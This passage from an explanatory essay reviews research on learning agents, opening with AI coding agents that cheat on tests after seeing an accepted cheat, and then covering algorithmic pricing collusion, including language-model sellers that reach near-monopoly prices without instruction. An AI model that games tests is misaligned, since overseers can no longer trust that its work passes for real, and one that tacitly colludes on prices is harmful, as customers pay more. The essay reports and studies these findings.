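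The habit also did not last well. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had first seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, only slightly above 32%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Cheating therefore spread easily between neighbouring agents but carried over poorly to new tasks, and a variant that disappears with each new task has little chance to accumulate. Persistent shared files or memories, or training on accepted work, might change that.

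Unlike the arithmetic agents, these agents had the rule and the signs of success in front of them. Some wrote that earlier acceptance suggested the approach was allowed, although such explanations may not reflect what produced the behaviour. The agents were imitating, with some room for strategy, and nobody intended the behaviour to spread more widely. The behaviour also depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 encountered an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

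### Pricing programs that stay above the competitive price

Pricing software raises the same question with money at stake. If two sellers' programs settle on high prices, customers pay more, whether or not anyone planned it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied this with Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of estimates of how much profit, now and later, each price will bring in each situation. In the main experiments there were two sellers and 15 possible prices, and a situation was the pair of prices in the previous period, which gives 225 situations and 3,375 entries in each table. After every sale period, the program updates one entry:

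new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate *α* sets how far new experience replaces old, and *δ* is the discount factor. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate.

The programs did not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. After about 850,000 periods on average, they settled on prices that brought profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The competitive level is the profit earned at prices where neither seller could gain by changing its price alone. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price for a period, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The extra profit shrank when the programs gave less weight to future profits, as expected if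 the prospect of later losses keeps prices high.

No selection occurs here, because the same two programs remain throughout. Slow learning is also a problem. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that German petrol prices change about once an hour, and at that rate 850,000 periods would take 97 years. Firms could shorten this by training a program in a simulation first or using a faster learning method.

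German petrol stations provide the best evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but nobody outside the firms knows which stations bought it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to rivals. Because stations might have adopted the software in response to margins that were already changing, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand.

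*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports that adopting pricing software raised fuel stations' margins by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher when all of them adopted than when none did. Margins did not rise when only some adopted, and stations without a local rival had no detectable gain. Software that only predicted demand better should have helped those stations too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. The data do not show what the software did, or whether rival stations had bought the same product.

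### Punishment, mistake or choice of settings

Economists disagree about why the programs keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues define collusion as a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes cuts, so high prices alone don't qualify. They interpret the price war after a forced cut as such a scheme. The petrol stations fit this interpretation to some extent, since after adopting pricing algorithms they became quicker to match a rival's price cut but no more likely to follow a rise. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), a Q-learning program also learned to punish a deviation for one period and then forgive it.

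Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that this happened in Calvano's market. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in that market and got the same high prices and the same response to a price cut. They then switched off learning and tested the finished programs. A forced price increase set off the same price war as a cut. In 89% of pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so the pair would have returned to them after any disturbance. They also gave the programs a rival that would keep its price high until it was undercut and then keep it low forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs undercut it.

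Their most telling test examined whether a program could gain by undercutting the high price. Cutting the price once and then returning to the old strategy lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But the best possible strategy against the same partner raised profit by 17.5% on average, and the programs had stopped experimenting before they found it. When programs from different pairs were matched, their prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices.

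This is strong evidence that these programs do not enforce high prices the way a cartel does. The high prices are still harmful, and a cautious rival that tried only a brief cut would still conclude that undercutting fails. The result with strangers also shows that the outcome depends on the history two programs share, which limits how robust it is. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar fall when they re-matched programs, but with learning switched on, profits partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

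High prices can also come from a statistical mistake. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers that estimate demand from their own past prices and sales but leave out their rivals' prices. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. The competitive price is $4, and the price that would maximise their joint profit is $6. If the two prices have tended to move together by equal amounts, a seller seems to lose only one sale for each $1 increase instead of two, because the rival's increase adds one back. The seller therefore estimates its demand as 12 − *p*, which makes $6 look like the best price. If the rival's price moves half as far, prices settle at $4.80, and if it moves independently, they settle at $4.

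Baek and colleagues prove that the prices can become correlated without coordination. If both sellers begin with similar average prices on the same side of the competitive price, they later adjust their prices in the same direction, and the error sustains itself. With two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible starting combinations meet this condition. Simulations based on rental housing in Boston gave similar results.

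When sellers all ignore their rivals, the prices they reach depend on how much they experiment. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, prove that prices return to the competitive level if sellers keep varying them at random by a constant amount. If the experiments fade, prices can end almost anywhere, including near the collusive level. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a review, similarly attributes some high prices to programs that receive data only on what their own price earned. In one comparison it describes, programs that also received data on what every other price would have earned reached competitive prices.

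Others place responsibility with the people who configure the software. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of settings as a game between two designers. Each picks a learning rate, a rate of experimentation and a discount factor from ten values apiece, and the researchers simulated each of the million possible combinations 40 times. When each designer picks the settings that earn the most against the other's, prices end only slightly above the competitive level. Highly collusive prices arise only when at least one designer uses settings that are not in their own interest, so the researchers conclude that such prices imply coordination between designers.

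That conclusion is too broad. Their programs never stop experimenting, and the profits lost to experimenting count against a designer. In Calvano's experiments, the programs gradually stop trying random prices, and only the final profits count. A firm that trains its program in a simulation loses no money on bad prices during training, so its best settings may be different. Two firms could also buy the same software with the same default settings without coordinating.

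### Which pricing programs firms would keep

In all of these accounts, the programs learn or calculate, and none is replaced by a more profitable rival. Selection would occur if firms dropped software that earned too little and bought what worked for others. Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms would quickly dismiss programs that were far from optimal. By that reasoning, a program that misses a 17.5% gain may not last if its owner can tell what it is missing.

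Selection of this kind might lower prices. Ignoring rivals' prices is the mistake that keeps prices high, and Wu and Zeevi find that in a mixed market, sellers who make it earn less than those who take rivals' prices into account. Like the owners who switch off their filters, each seller gains by improving its estimates, but when they all do so, they lose the high price, which in this case benefits customers.

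Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, reports a similar pattern among language models. Four sellers were told to maximise long-run profit and were given the last 20 periods of prices and their own short notes. The instructions did not mention coordination. Over 200 periods in which all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents gained 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents gained none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. These were the companies' cheapest models, with reasoning at the lowest setting.

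In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest price, but DeepSeek undercut it slightly and earned the most. If firms switched to whichever model earned the most in their own market, Gemini would lose users to DeepSeek, and a market of DeepSeek agents is much less collusive. Lee did not simulate such switching, and a firm might prefer a smaller share of a more profitable market. These agents also come closest to acting strategically, since they had a stated goal, saw how their rivals responded and wrote plans, and they needed 200 periods rather than 850,000.

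### What competition law looks for

Competition law in most countries prohibits agreements between competitors, so investigators look for messages or meetings in which firms reached one. A firm may lawfully watch its rival's price and match it. In a 1988 decision that Carissimo and colleagues quote, a US appeals court said the law allows this "not because such pricing is desirable (it is not)" but because courts could hardly devise a remedy. A judge can't sensibly order a petrol station to ignore the prices posted across the road, for example.

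Pricing programs can produce high prices without any agreement between firms. According to Clark and Ershov, a firm that adopts such software on its own would not break the law in most jurisdictions. Competitors may break the law, however, if they use a common supplier that pools their data, since the supplier may then coordinate their pricing. By 2023, tenants and others had brought more than 20 lawsuits in the United States on this theory against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents.

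The remedy depends on why prices are high. If programs learn to punish price cuts, regulators could test them in simulated markets before firms use them and ban those that retaliate, as Clark and Ershov suggest. That test would miss high prices caused by a statistical mistake, and it might wrongly fail a pair of programs that return to the same price after any disturbance. If the designers chose the settings together, ordinary law already applies, but someone has to prove that they did. Breaking up established pairs of programs, for instance by helping new sellers to enter, would interrupt the effect that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found, but only until the programs learned again.

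Some legislators have tried to extend the idea of an agreement to information that passes between programs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, criticise recent laws in California and New York, and proposals in Congress, for trying to suppress implicit communication. They prove that for a broad class of programs that learn from their own results, there are games in which the history of play always contains information that the players can profit from. A rule against all such information would therefore prohibit some programs that compete properly. The proof uses specially constructed games, and in some simple pricing games certain programs do reach the competitive price. It shows that these programs cannot be guaranteed to avoid the problem in every game, but not how often the problem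 arises in real markets.

An auditor could instead judge a seller by its results, using the seller's records to check whether it would have earned more by replacing one of its prices with a different one every time. A seller that passes up such gains is either running a poor program or keeping its price high for some other reason, and the auditor doesn't need to decide which. But the auditor does need to know the seller's true costs because, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* notes, a collusive price can look like the competitive price of a seller with higher costs.
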